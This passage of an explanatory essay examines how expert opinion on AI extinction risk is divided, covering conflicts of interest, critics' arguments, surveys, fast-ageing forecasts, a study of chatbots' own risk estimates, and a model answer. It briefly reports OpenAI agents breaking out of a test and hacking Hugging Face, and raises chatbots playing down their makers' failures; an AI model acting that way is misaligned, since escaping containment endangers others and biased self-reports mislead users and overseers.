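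It is hard to say which answer serves the developers. A reassuring one helps them sell products and avoid regulation. But an alarming one makes their technology look powerful, and TVW reports the suspicion that it could lead to rules that favour large companies over small ones. In Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios*, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, calls such warnings "sci-fi" and says they help the companies recruit. The cigarette companies stood to gain only from reassuring answers, which made their claims easier to discount. Coxon gave up a job to issue his warning, which is good evidence that he means it but not that he is right.

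Safety organisations also have a stake, because donors support them when the danger seems serious. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so it would be embarrassing for him to conclude that superhuman AI probably wouldn't kill everyone.

Critics have reputations to protect too. LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has for years called fears of an AI takeover overblown, and he now runs a company developing an alternative to today's language models. He told TVW that the biggest danger is a few companies controlling AI and, through it, the information people receive.

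The critics don't all make the same argument:

- Eric Xing, a professor at Carnegie Mellon with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, told Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that designing a deadly virus is much easier than making one that works.
- Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects that nobody has stated the claim in a way that evidence could disprove.
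- Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no comparable past events and no accepted theory to calculate them from.
- Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, doubts that language models will lead to human-level AI, but he signed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

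Setting aside claims from interested parties worked for tobacco, but on AI risk it would exclude most of the people who have studied the question. Many academic researchers take money from AI companies, and donors who worry about AI have funded both AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute. An assistant can still check each argument. The strength of Xing's point about laboratories doesn't depend on who makes it. Soares replies that an AI system could use an automated laboratory, and biologists can judge whether existing ones are good enough.

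### Where the experts agree

The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, written by more than 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio, concluded that AI systems at the time could not yet cause the loss of control that people fear, but were improving at relevant skills such as working independently. It also said that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is.

Experts agree more about research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets out priorities that researchers from universities, AI developers and governments broadly share. Grace's respondents also widely agreed that reducing AI risks deserved more research. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth therefore agreed with both statements,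 which is consistent if they think the risk is exaggerated but still worth working on.

Experts also think smaller disasters are more likely. The 2026 panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that, by 2050, AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of risk and gave 18 of them each a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changed. NDTV summarised this as a 10% chance of catastrophic harm from AI, omitting that the figure applied to each of 18 risks. In the study, "catastrophic" could also mean a loss of more than $100 billion with no deaths. An assistant that mixed up these thresholds could make experts sound far more worried about extinction than they are.

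### Forecasts that went out of date

Expert forecasts about AI can be out of date before anyone publishes them. METR, an independent research group, estimates the length of the longest software task that an AI model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute began asking its panel what it would be by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

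Longer-range forecasts have also changed quickly. In 2022, respondents to AI Impacts' survey gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060, and a year later respondents put that date at 2047.

A mistake about speed also affects estimates of the danger. Take an invented expert who puts the risk of a catastrophe at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, and who thinks the two equally likely. Their overall estimate is

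0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10% = 6%

If new results make them 80% sure that progress will be rapid, the estimate rises to 8.4%, even though they have learned nothing new about how dangerous either kind of AI would be.

*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports AI Impacts' next survey, from 2024, and sums up the results as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Those researchers answered well before July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The 2026 panel finished its forecasts a month before the attack. The attack might change some experts' estimates, though it doesn't show that AI could kill everyone, so an assistant should give both the date the experts answered and the publication date.

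Corrections can also get lost. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported one result as a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, but readers pointed out that the panel had never given such a probability. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) includes the correction that the experts had predicted, on average, that 23% of the panel would later say rapid progress best described what had happened. A model trained on the first version might still repeat the mistake.

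### What chatbots say about AI risk

In November 2026, Kauk put the general AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. The researchers' answers were five times as spread out. Newer models' answers were even closer together. In 88% of answers, the most likely cause was loss of control.

The 241 models learned from much of the same text, so their answers should not be counted as 241 independent expert opinions, and 18% of their explanations mentioned experts, researchers, surveys or forecasts. But someone who asked several chatbots could easily conclude that 10% is the accepted figure. If people then publish "AI puts the risk at 10%", later models may learn the figure from that as well.

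More expensive models tended to give higher estimates. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% for a model priced at $0.03 per million input tokens (the pieces of text a model reads) to 13.2% for one priced at $16. More expensive models are usually more capable, so Kauk considers whether their higher estimates reflect better information about what AI can do. The results don't show this, and the models may just have been trained on different text. Letting models reason for longer barely changed their estimates but made them less certain.

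Kauk's prompt required models to give a number without searching the web, so their answers don't show how they would explain the disagreement to someone who asked an ordinary question. He also didn't ask the models about the companies that made them.

That is where a developer's conflict of interest would be easiest to see. OpenAI's stated goal of protecting its reputation could encourage ChatGPT to play down the company's failures. Anthropic tells Claude to be as candid about Anthropic as about anyone else, but that doesn't guarantee Claude will be. Researchers could ask ChatGPT and Claude about the Hugging Face attack and about a similar incident at Anthropic. If each chatbot described its own maker's incident more gently than the other did, that would suggest bias. Swapping the company names in an invented incident would be a stricter test, because the facts would be identical.

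### An answer for a divided field

If a user asks whether AI could cause human extinction, a good answer might be:

> It might, but experts disagree widely about how likely that is, and some think nobody can give a meaningful number. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, half put the chance of extinction or a similar permanent loss of human power at 5% or more, but answers ranged from 0% to 100%. Those who worry most think we could build systems much more capable than us and be unable to control them. Others think AI will remain a tool we can switch off, or that killing everyone would be too hard. Most agree that the risk deserves more research. Many experts on both sides have money or reputations at stake, and the company that made me sells AI, so it's worth reading people who disagree with each other. I can go through the strongest arguments on each side.

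The answer doesn't call anyone a "doomer" or a "denier", and it mentions the 5% without presenting it as the expert consensus. It should still correct plain errors, such as the claim that most AI researchers expect extinction or that only people outside the field worry about it. If the user asks for the assistant's own estimate, the assistant can give one but should add that the number probably reflects what people have written about the subject.
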